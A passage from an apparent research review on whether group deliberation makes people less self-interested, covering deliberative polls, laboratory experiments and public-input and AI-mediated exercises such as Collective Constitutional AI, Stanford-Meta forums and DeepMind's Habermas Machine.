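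This test could have missed some conformity because it compared opinions before the event with opinions two months later, by which time people who had given in to their group might have changed back. It is also hard to distinguish other explanations using Sanders's data. He found no consistent effect of gains in knowledge, the quality of the discussion or how useful people found the experts. The few clear results were no more than chance would be expected to produce.

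The timing of the changes is more informative, because pressure from a discussion group can't explain a change that came before the discussion. Attenders' average on the climate question had already reached 6.29 when they arrived and was 6.65 when they left, so more than half of that rise happened before they met in groups. The same is true of the smaller rise in sympathy for immigrants. The organisers had sent out briefing material in advance, and some people had probably read it or started following the news. In New Haven, by contrast, the briefing sent to people's homes had hardly changed their views on tax sharing.

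### Like-minded groups in Finland

In the Turku experiment, opponents of immigration who talked only with other opponents became slightly more willing to consider immigrants' views. If being with like-minded people is enough to cause polarization, they should have become less willing. Supporters in like-minded groups also became more willing, which either polarization or a general increase in sympathy could explain. *Deliberative Distortions* cites a separate 2015 analysis of the participants' opinions as broadly consistent with its own finding of little polarization.

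The Turku groups had facilitators and discussion rules, which most conversations among like-minded people lack. In another Finnish experiment, published by Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund in 2019, like-minded groups that talked freely became more extreme, but those that followed deliberative rules didn't. Since the groups were like-minded in both conditions, this is the most useful comparison for explaining why Colorado and Turku had such different results.

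Even without rules, like-minded groups don't always become more extreme. In the Karlsruhe dictator game, the selfish groups voted to give more than their members had chosen to give alone.

### Discussion, solitary reflection and information

In 2017, researchers randomly assigned residents of two American states to discuss immigration reform, think about it alone or only receive information. The AJPS article analyses answers from 402 people. Of these, 198 discussed the issue in 39 moderated online groups, typing messages for up to an hour. Another 102 worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in a survey designed to make skipping difficult. The remaining 102 received the material but could skip it.

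Everyone then answered 41 questions. This table shows the effects in percentage points, compared with receiving information alone.

| Outcome | Discussion | Solitary reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfaction with the session | 10 | 4 |
| Feeling that one's mind had changed | 9 | 5 |
| Enthusiasm about the issue | 9 | 3 |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 4 | 7 |
| All outcomes together | 5.8 | 3.3 |

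People who had talked were more likely to feel that they had changed their minds, but they hadn't learned more facts than people who had thought alone. (They may have learned fewer, though the difference could easily be chance.) So something besides the facts seems to have made the difference, which could have been hearing how others weighed those facts or social influence. The survey didn't measure self-interest, and people could feel that they had changed their minds whichever direction they moved.

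The experiment also gives some evidence about who benefits from discussion. The extra benefit of talking over thinking alone was about 4 points for non-white participants and 2 for white ones, and it was similar for people with and without degrees. In a group of five, the model's estimate of the extra benefit is 1 point for a lone woman and 4 for each man with her, compared with 1 point for a lone man and 3 for each woman with him. These estimates are too imprecise to prove that being outnumbered matters, but they fit Karpowitz and Mendelberg's findings. They also concern how much people got out of the session, and a satisfied participant may still have had little influence.

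### Which design features limit distortion?

Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups and mock juries in several ways, each of which should mainly prevent a particular kind of distortion.

Mixed groups and balanced briefings work against one-sided arguments. A briefing that sets out both sides gives everyone arguments they may lack, and random assignment makes it likely that someone at the table believes them. But random selection is never perfect, and *Deliberative Distortions* notes that people who are young, less educated, socially marginal or uninterested in the topic are especially likely to be missing.

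Participants in a deliberative poll don't have to reach a verdict, so they are under less pressure to agree than jurors who must settle on one sum. They can leave with the views they came with. They can also argue that a tax would hurt tenants, but moderators discourage them from announcing which policy they support or taking a show of hands. That should limit social comparison, since people find it harder to move toward the others' choices without knowing them.

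Moderators can also stop confident members from talking over the rest, which should limit domination. Private questionnaires let people who only pretended to agree give their real opinions.

These explanations are sensible, but most have little direct evidence. The 21 polls all had broadly the same format, so comparing them can't show which part of it matters. The evidence is strongest for rules, because the later Finnish experiment varied them while keeping the groups like-minded. Karpowitz and Mendelberg's results also suggest that no single decision rule is best. Requiring unanimity may protect a woman who is outnumbered, but it also gives everyone else a reason to press the last dissenter to give in.

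The good results from deliberative polls therefore may not apply to citizens' assemblies, whose members have to agree on joint recommendations, often after months in which they have learned each other's views.

### Do better-informed people serve themselves?

Moderators can share out speaking time more easily than knowledge. People who know more about a policy may also stand to gain from it, and they can choose what to tell the others. In *Deliberative structures and their impact on voting under economic conflict*, Brandts, Gerhards and Mechtenberg (2021) created this situation in a Hamburg laboratory with 468 participants.

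In each round, three informed and three uninformed players voted on policies A, B and C. The points they earned depended on whether the economy was in a good or a bad state, and each state was equally likely.

| Policy | Good state: informed | Good state: uninformed | Bad state: informed | Bad state: uninformed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 |

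Each informed player received a private hint about whether the state was good or bad, and the hint was correct 70% of the time. In the good state, everyone earns the most under A. In the bad state, B produces the largest total earnings, but uninformed players earn more under C.

The informed players therefore have a reason to lie in the bad state. If they tell the truth and the uninformed players vote for C, the vote is a tie between B and C, and a random draw gives each informed player 10 points on average. If they convince the uninformed players that the state is good, those players vote for A, the informed players vote for B, and the tie gives each informed player 15 points on average.

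The public-spirit weight, γ, shows how much regard for others honesty would take. Lying gives the six players an average of 10 points each, compared with 12.5 for telling the truth. An informed player who is sure that the state is bad will prefer the truth if

(1 − γ) × 10 + γ × 12.5 > (1 − γ) × 15 + γ × 10

which requires a γ above two thirds. An uninformed player who hears the truth and must choose between B and C faces an equally demanding choice. B gives her 10 points and an average of 15, while C gives her 20 and an average of 10, so she will also prefer B only if her γ is above two thirds.

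The researchers varied who could talk before the vote. They counted it as a lie when at least two of the three informed players reported a good state even though most of their hints had indicated a bad one.

| Who could talk | How often the informed players lied |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone, in public | 22% |
| Only the informed players, in public | 11% |
| Only the informed players, first in private and then in public | 35% |

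Better-informed people used discussion to serve themselves, but in a minority of cases. They lied most often when they could confer privately first, perhaps because private talk made them more loyal to one another. It also let them all learn the truth and still deceive the others. In the public formats, an informed player who lied also misled her own partners, who needed her hint to work out the true state.

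Brandts and colleagues expected the most honesty when everyone could talk, but informed players lied about twice as often in that condition as when only they could write messages. They were more likely to lie if an uninformed player had recommended C in the previous round or if an earlier lie had worked. Uninformed players were less likely to vote for the efficient policy when informed players had been disrespectful. The researchers describe a vicious circle in which each side's selfishness encourages the other's.

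Letting everyone write also had an advantage. After an honest report of a bad state, uninformed players were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for B than when only the informed players could write. They were giving up points so that the group would earn more, whereas the Texas polls could measure only people's stated willingness to make such sacrifices. But the estimates imply that the share of uninformed players who voted this way fell from about 46% in the first round to about 12% in the twentieth.

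The chats lasted two minutes and had no moderator. Players met a new group each round, so they couldn't build trust or a reputation, and nobody could check what the informed players said. In a deliberative poll, opposing experts can correct one another, and the briefing gives everyone some of the facts. Both make it harder to lie about what a policy would do, though an expert can still mislead people by leaving things out.

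### Self-interest that the measures miss

Even an honest discussion without polarization or domination can have a selfish result. Suppose a citizens' panel considers sending its town's waste to a landfill beside another town. Average support falls from 0.70 to 0.65, the spread stays the same, and the advantaged members had started at 0.75. Homogenization is then zero, while polarization and domination are both −0.05. These scores would not worry an organiser, but the panel still wants to send its waste to people who had no say. The scores don't reflect this because they only measure change from the group's starting point, and this group favoured itself from the start.

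Advantaged speakers can also present their own interests as the common good. Suppose a town is deciding how to fund flood defences, and owners of expensive houses argue for a flat charge because it "treats everyone equally". Support for the charge starts at 0.80 among the better-off half of the group and 0.40 among the rest, so the group's average is 0.60. If the argument raises the others' support to 0.60, the average rises to 0.70 and domination is 0.10. But if poorer residents had heard the same argument for years and already supported the charge as strongly as the rich, there would be no movement to detect.

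A positive domination score can also be harmless, because better-educated members may have started closer to the view everyone would reach after learning the facts. For example, they may have already known that the flood barrier works.

Researchers could distinguish these cases by recording who would gain from each policy. If groups move toward the view of their better-off members only on policies that would benefit those members, self-interest is the likely reason. If they do so just as often on policies that would cost the better-off money, knowledge is a better explanation. *Deliberative Distortions* doesn't sort its 139 issues this way, so its near-zero average for income could combine a score of 0.05 on policies that favour the better-off with −0.05 on an equal number that don't.

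## Publicly sourced constitutions for AI models

Researchers who run deliberative polls can compare people's views before and after they talk, but this is rarely possible for exercises in which AI developers have asked the public how their models should behave. The best known of these exercises produced a *model constitution*, a written list of principles that a developer uses to train a model's behaviour.

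| Exercise | What participants did | Did they talk to one another? | Did researchers survey them before and after? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public constitution (2023) | Proposed rules and voted on them | No | No |
| Stanford and Meta's deliberative poll (2023) | Discussed proposals over a weekend | Yes | Yes |
| The moral graph (2024) | Described their values to a chatbot and judged which values were wiser | No | No |
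| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec (2025) | Ranked a model's answers | No | No |

None of the four asked people to give anything up for the rules they supported.

### How 1,000 Americans supplied a constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked Americans to suggest rules for a chatbot. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the process:

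1. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted a lot of spam.
2. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes they could add statements of their own. The researchers supplied 21 "seed" statements to start things off.
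3. Participants submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant suggestions, which left 275.
4. Software sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers kept the statements with the most agreement across both groups.
5. They merged similar statements and rewrote each one to begin "Choose the response that". The result was a constitution of 75 principles.

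Participants cast about 38 votes each. They could read one another's statements but couldn't reply or ask for reasons. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation might have produced "a more reflective public voice". The constitution includes the principle "Choose the response that is most fair and impartial", but this can't be evidence that discussion made anyone less selfish, because participants didn't discuss the statements and nobody measured their values beforehand.

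The instructions may have encouraged participants to answer as citizens, with the public good in mind. The researchers told them that they wanted the AI to follow "the public's values" because many people would use it. In OpenAI's later survey, by contrast, people ranked answers by their own preference.

### How the selection favoured impartial rules

Each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the second group that did. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to get into the constitution. The researchers chose this cutoff so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

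This method can produce an impartial constitution from thoroughly partisan voters. Suppose the two groups support different political parties, and nearly everyone would like the chatbot to help their own side:

| Statement | First group agrees | Second group agrees | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favour the first group's party | 90% | 5% | 0.045 | Rejected |
| Favour the second group's party | 5% | 90% | 0.045 | Rejected |
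| Present both parties' views fairly | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Accepted |

Each side supports fairness because it is the best protection against a chatbot that works for its opponents. Behind a veil of ignorance, people can make a similar choice out of self-interest.

The publicly sourced constitution emphasised objectivity and balance more than Anthropic's did. Participants may have favoured these values because they sincerely believed in fairness, because they feared the other side's propaganda, or both.

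One seed statement proposed that the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another that it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither got enough agreement across the two groups. Yet the final constitution includes a principle that favours responses encouraging "the common good between humans". That principle doesn't mention giving anything up, so people could agree with it whatever their public-spirit weight, γ.

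The method also makes it hard to pass a rule that burdens one group, because about 72% of that group's members have to agree even when everyone in the other group does. Passing such a rule would be good evidence of public spirit, but hardly any of the 75 principles mention a burden on ordinary users.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring is stricter than majority rule, since a statement with 95% support in one group and 75% in the other would score 0.71 and narrowly fail. But it protects a minority only if the software puts that minority in its own group. If the 10% of people who would lose from a rule are spread evenly across both groups, the rule will still score 0.81 even if they all vote against it.

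Moderation probably had a smaller effect on how impartial the rules sound. For example, moderators removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the chatbot had no way to do this, although the statement would have put other people's safety above the user's wishes. The standard wording may also have mattered. A sentence that begins "The AI should" has no obvious place for "because it would help me", so participants could leave out their own interests without deciding to hide them.

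Some principles serve users, such as choosing the response that is "as helpful to the user as possible", which was a seed statement, or the one that is "more convenient". Heavy chatbot users may have supported these principles for their own benefit, but Huang and colleagues didn't report how those users voted. They also didn't break the votes down by demographic group, partly to protect participants' privacy.

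The public constitution also suggests whom participants had in mind. Anthropic's constitution had four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries. The public one has none, although one seed statement was about respecting non-Western perspectives. It does require the model to treat everyone equally and act as an assistant to all human beings. The American participants may have cared less about foreigners, or they may have thought that a general rule already covered them.

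### What the constitution did to the model

Huang and colleagues found that the two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. They then trained one model on each constitution, keeping the rest of the training the same. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model compares possible answers against the principles and the developer trains the chatbot toward the better ones.

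The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Human raters found them about equally helpful and slightly preferred Anthropic's version for harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a test of whether models rely on stereotypes when a question leaves out important information.

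The models also answered some questions differently. The public model explained why the moon landing was real, while the other declined to give a view. The public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, probably because one of its principles favoured the response that is "least scary".

This is good evidence that public input can change a model's behaviour. The lower bias came from training on the whole list of principles, so we can't trace it to public spirit or any other motive among participants. Huang and colleagues also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. In 2025, *C3AI* noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle.

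### A chatbot that asks about values

Some researchers have tried to get participants to reflect more. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), Konya, Schirch and colleagues used a language model to turn points of agreement into draft policy clauses. Experts and members of the public then helped revise the draft before a final vote.

For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) recruited 500 Americans who resembled the population in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three difficult requests that a chatbot might receive, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion. An interviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4 then asked what they would pay attention to when answering it, and summarised the value behind their reply on a card.

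Participants next read short stories, written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. If most people thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The result was a *moral graph* of 85 values and 100 arrows. A value ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other values, especially values that rank highly themselves.

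Half of the participants finished within 15 minutes. Afterwards, 70% agreed that they had learned something about other people's values, and 75% that they had gained respect for the other participants. But they had talked only to the chatbot, and the researchers didn't survey them beforehand. Their answers show that they liked the process, but give little evidence of whether their values changed.

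The interview also filtered out self-interest. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as something a person considers part of living well, which excludes purely practical aims. Another of the three requests came from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework. A participant might want the son to behave mainly so the parent can have a quiet evening. The chatbot would ask what deeper good this served, and the participant might end up with a card about family closeness. The wish for quiet would not appear in the data, though the participant might still care about it just as much.

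GPT-4's stories could have influenced the results as well, because the researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story might sway people. They could test this by showing half the participants a story in which the same person makes the opposite change. If most people in each group approve of the change they read about, they are probably responding to the storytelling.

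Among participants who said that they had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which rose toward the top of the ranking as the researchers included more people's judgments. Klingefjord and colleagues treat this as a sign that the method finds expertise. These participants also had a strong personal interest in how a chatbot talks about abortion. But the value couldn't have risen without support from others, so their self-interest alone doesn't explain the result.

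Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot resolve conflicts in which one side has to lose, and they suggest voting or separate personalised models for those cases. This seriously limits the method's use for studying self-interest, which matters most in such conflicts.

### Deliberative polls on AI

The Stanford polls come much closer to testing the effect of discussion. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about how chatbots should treat their users. Software moderated their small-group video calls and prompted quiet members to speak. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) describes the event, which Stanford ran with Meta and the Behavioural Insights Team.

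This table shows support for four of the proposals before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Draw on the user's national organisations, unless their views conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 53% → 61% | 58% → 70% | 60% → 68% | 51% → 62% |
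| Draw on views from the country that created the chatbot | 72% → 77% | 41% → 51% | 39% → 48% | 45% → 58% |

(These are the participants' changes alone. Another 1,108 people answered both surveys without deliberating, so that the researchers could check what would have happened anyway. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the control group completed the study, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.)

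The clearest change was toward opposing the use of people's conversations without telling them. But a user who takes this position protects herself as well as everyone else, so we can't infer her γ from her answer.

The human-rights condition is more informative because it protects people whom the user may never meet. Support for it rose in all four countries, but in the United States support rose for all seven proposals about whose perspectives a chatbot should use, including those that ignored human rights. Support may have risen partly because fewer people were undecided. On the privacy questions, the share of Americans who answered "don't know" fell from about 10% to 3%.

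National self-interest can explain at most part of the rise in support for the last proposal. Many leading chatbots are American, and support rose most in the United States, but it also rose by about 10 points in Germany and Spain, where people would often be accepting a foreign point of view.

Chang and colleagues also compared people who had used chatbots with people who hadn't. Non-users were generally more cautious and much less willing to let chatbots give offensive answers. The gaps generally narrowed as both groups moved toward each other. One would expect this if people's own position came to matter less. However, the share of participants who had used a chatbot rose by 7 to 12 points between the surveys, so some of the non-users may have tried one and liked it.

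Meta had an interest in the outcome and chose the countries. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by 4 to 9 points, which might seem suspicious. But an advisory committee vetted the briefing material, and participants turned against a use of personal data that a company might find profitable.

Meta and Stanford held another poll in 2024, with 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* presents the results as broad support for personalised AI, within limits. Stanford FSI's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* puts more weight on participants' wish for control and their discomfort when AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, complete tasks without making clear what they are doing. The two accounts are compatible, but they show how much a sponsor can influence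 which result people remember.

By November 2025, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft had joined Meta in a poll of 503 people in the United States and India. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks and were open to medical and financial uses if users had safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. The Lab has announced a larger forum for 2026, and the Collective Intelligence Project has joined the effort.

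These are mostly questions about what users want for themselves. A different forum that month, with 550 participants according to Meta, asked about privacy and wearable devices. That topic could be a better test, because a person who wears a camera benefits while strangers lose some privacy. Researchers could check whether discussion makes people who want such a device more willing to accept limits on recording others.

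In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 340 others served as controls. Employers would have to pay to comply with such a law, while job applicants might welcome the protection. If discussion makes people more public-spirited, the two groups' views should move closer together. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) mentions that Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law.

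### OpenAI's survey and who thought about everyone else

OpenAI used its 2025 survey to check its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. One of its models used the Spec to rank the same answers that participants had ranked, and the two rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

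Participants judged each answer in isolation. OpenAI notes that someone could rank an erotic story without considering children's safety. Its staff then reviewed proposals based on the rankings, considering wider risks the survey had left out. They adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

In effect, members of the public gave their preferences, and OpenAI decided how those preferences would affect everyone else. We can't infer that participants were selfish, since nobody asked them to consider other people. We also can't assume that OpenAI's decisions were purely public-spirited, because the company has commercial interests.

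Researchers could change the survey slightly by asking people to rank the answers twice, once for their own use and once for everyone the model might affect. If the two rankings were nearly the same, discussion would have little self-interest to remove. If they differed, the researchers could let half of the participants discuss the answers and see whether their personal rankings moved toward their public ones.

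### From public input to a constitution council

The 2023 experiment didn't become Anthropic's normal practice. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* points out that a small internal team wrote Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, with input from the model and some outside experts. In 2025, Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 people how they used its model Claude and what they hoped to use it for. All of them were users, so the interviews would have left out an illustrator who has lost work to AI and refuses to use it. The questions also invited people to answer as customers.

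Landemore wants developers to start with a global consultation run by AI models, then hold online discussions between people, and finally organise citizens' assemblies around the world. The later stages would let people challenge the results of the consultation.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans spend three months learning about AI and then select three constitutions for AI models. Developers, research organisations and members of the public could submit candidates, though a public submission would need 100,000 signatures. The federal government would buy only AI models that followed one of the three constitutions.

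Cohen's condition is that participants expect their conclusion to take effect, and Frazier's council would meet it better than any exercise AI companies have run. The council's members would also have interests at stake, because a constitution could affect how readily a model replaces their work or how it discusses their political party.

However, selecting three constitutions could weaken members' incentive to consider other people. Suppose 34 members mainly want convenience for users, 33 want protection for workers, and 33 want whatever helps American companies. The three blocs could agree to support each other's choices. A developer would then need to adopt only one of the three constitutions, and might pick the one that burdened it least.

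People outside the United States would have no seat on the council, although many of them use American models. Requiring agreement across political groups wouldn't protect them. If 90% of each group wanted chatbots to favour American firms, the proposal would score 0.81 under the method Anthropic used and pass easily. The council could invite people from other countries to give evidence, but its members could still ignore them.

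The proposal would also let researchers study the effect of discussion. Since the briefing would take place months before any decision, they could survey members privately when they are chosen, after the briefing, and after they debate the constitutions. Each time, researchers could ask whether members would accept a rule that made AI less useful to them but protected people abroad. If support rose only after the debate, learning about AI would be an unlikely explanation.

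## AI-written consensus statements and AI-run discussions

In Anthropic's 2023 exercise, participants voted on one another's rules but couldn't reply to them. That year, researchers at Google DeepMind were testing the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, which takes people's replies into account without bringing the participants together. It uses language models to draft a *consensus statement*, a text meant to express what a group with differing opinions can jointly endorse, and redrafts it after members criticise it.

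### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on small groups in the United Kingdom, usually of five people. A group spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The steps were:

1. Each member privately writes a paragraph giving an opinion and the reasons for it.
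2. A language model reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements. DeepMind had trained it further on statements that earlier participants rated highly.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, given what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. If one candidate would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, this rule elects it.
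5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. Members rank these themselves, and the same rule picks the group's winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winning statement.
7. The system uses the critiques to write revised statements. Members rank those too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up paper by Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), reports that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 did the most to produce statements that groups endorsed highly. An earlier version of the system had added up how strongly each member was likely to favour a statement. The paper explains that strength of feeling is hard to compare between people, and that people could gain an advantage by exaggerating theirs. But rankings don't show when one member stands to lose far more than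 the others, which is the weakness Flanigan and colleagues identified.

### What the 2024 experiments found

Altogether, 5,734 people took part. To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, compared with 105), which accounted for some of their advantage, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative. They saw no clear difference in whether the two kinds of statement included the minority's view.

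Participants preferred the statement revised after their critiques over the original in about two thirds of cases. In a separate experiment, participants ranked revised statements higher when the machine had been given their critiques than when it hadn't.

The researchers measured *group agreement* as the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of members on each side of a question. A group that splits three to two scores 20, and a unanimous group scores 100. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants, agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person moving from the minority to the majority in a group of five raises its score by 40 points, so one such switch in every five groups would produce the same average rise. In the first experiment, the share of groups that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

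Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, and their agreement didn't change. They also didn't write critiques, which might explain the result. But groups that preferred a human mediator's statement also converged, even though they had no critique stage. This suggests that a good group statement matters more than whether an AI wrote it.

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much weight minority opinions had in the statements, using software that places a text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29% in the original statements and 36% in the revised ones, probably because people in the minority had more to criticise. Members' own views still moved toward the majority more often than away from it. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority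 in 20% to 26%.

"Minority" here means the people who disagreed with most of their group, and they may not be disadvantaged. If four tenants want a tax on expensive houses and one wealthy owner opposes it, giving the minority extra weight favours the owner.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

In April and May 2023, the researchers held an online assembly of 200 people whom the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit organisation, had selected to reflect the UK population. They met for an hour a week over three weeks and used the Habermas Machine on nine questions, without expert witnesses. Group agreement rose about as much as before, and on several questions the groups' opinions moved in the same direction.

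| Position | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two changes than for the other three. Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the researchers couldn't rule out chance.

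The change on asylum is the most promising sign of public spirit, because people seeking asylum weren't in the groups and most participants had nothing to gain from admitting them. But the assembly had no comparison group, and participants gave up nothing by supporting a more open policy on a questionnaire. Support for national pride also rose, which doesn't suggest that participants became more sympathetic to outsiders in general.

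### Agreement and self-interest

Participants never talked to one another, so the loyalty that explained most of the change among rich players in Lyon should be weak here. They also wrote in private, so they had less reason to try to impress others. But they learned roughly where their group stood, so conformity and social comparison could still have influenced them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether people moved further toward the majority when more of the statements they read leaned that way, and found no clear relationship.

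The study can't show whether anyone became less selfish. The researchers asked participants for their position on each issue, how important they thought it was, and their demographics. The measures they list don't include what each person stood to gain or lose, or any later private choice with money at stake. But they did record the age and income of the assembly's members, who discussed the retirement age and the minimum wage. If age and income predicted members' opinions on these topics less well afterwards, that would be some evidence that the public-spirit weight, γ, rose. The researchers have published their data, so others may be able to check this.

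Group agreement can't show whether people have moved from self-interest toward the public good, because a selfish consensus scores as high as a generous one. For example, five hill residents who all refuse to pay for flood defences would score 100 for agreement.

A statement can also win support by being vague. "The town should protect its residents from flooding while keeping costs fair" would suit both a family by the river and a homeowner who thinks she should pay nothing. Good writing may also win support. Participants reported no change in their view in 60% of discussions, yet in 67% they chose the final group statement over their original text as the best expression of what they thought. So in at least a quarter of cases, people whose views hadn't changed preferred the group's wording to their own.

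Another possibility is that the statement is a bargain. Suppose five residents consider three statements about a flood barrier, with these monthly gains and losses:

| Statement | Two hill residents, each | Two river residents, each | One other resident | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: build nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: build a high barrier and charge everyone equally | −1 | 10 | −1 | 3.4 |
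| C: build a low barrier, charge river residents more and grit the hill roads | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 |

If all five are perfectly selfish, C beats A by five votes to none and B by three to two, so the Schulze method elects C. Everyone can endorse it, since it leaves each of them better off than building nothing. But if all five cared only about the average, they would unanimously choose B. A hill resident prefers B only if

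(1 − γ) × (−1) + γ × 3.4 > (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × 2.2

which requires a γ above about 0.63. In this example, the group can reach a statement that all its members endorse without any of them giving weight to the others. Such a bargain may still be fair and useful, as Mansbridge and her co-authors would point out.

The language model may also make selfish opinions look less selfish. If a participant writes "I don't want to pay for other people's houses", a statement that mentions "concerns about affordability" will probably win more support than one that quotes her. Elster thought that having to speak in impartial terms limits what selfish people can ask for. When a model rewords their opinions in those terms, they don't have to do it themselves, and nobody holds them to the stated principle afterwards.

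### What critics say about the goal of agreement

Several critics question whether a mediator should aim for agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be designed to produce consensus. On this view, the Habermas Machine's aim conflicts with the ideas of the philosopher it is named after. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, examines the idea of democracy built into the system. The choices of what to optimise, what data to train on and how to combine rankings each reflect an assumption about what deliberation is for.

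Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the study's results but argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues don't list participants' attitudes toward one another among their measures, so we can't tell whether the process brought them closer. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that deliberative uses of AI tend to ignore the organised groups that compete for power in real politics. A trade association that will lose money under a policy will still oppose it after five participants endorse a statement supporting it.

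Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They point out that a group statement can describe several opinions, and that someone may endorse it as the result of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. This is a reasonable defence of the system, but it makes endorsement even weaker evidence of what people want.

### Does the model push people toward its own views?

If a language model is biased toward a policy, its statements might gradually persuade participants to support it. Tessler and colleagues looked for this effect in the citizens' assembly. Groups that saw more statements on the "agree" side of their members' opinions didn't move significantly further toward agreeing (p = 0.15). This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. The test also wouldn't detect influence that came from which considerations the statements mentioned.

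A later paper gives more reason for concern. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked 879 people in groups of three to divide a donation budget among charities, with $7,200 at stake in total. Participants discussed each division by text for five minutes, then made their final choices individually. In the first study, with 204 people, the facilitator was one of three AI models. In the second, with 675, groups had no facilitator, a version of Google's Gemini that mainly summarised, or a version that followed principles for keeping discussions on track.

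AI facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement, but it changed some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, or $5.50 of every $100. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitator had influenced the result.

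The money went to charity whatever people chose, so the experiment didn't test self-interest. Participants also knew that groups with more agreement would have more say over the donations, which gave them a reason to compromise. Still, the experiment shows that agreement and satisfaction, the usual measures of success, can miss a facilitator's influence.

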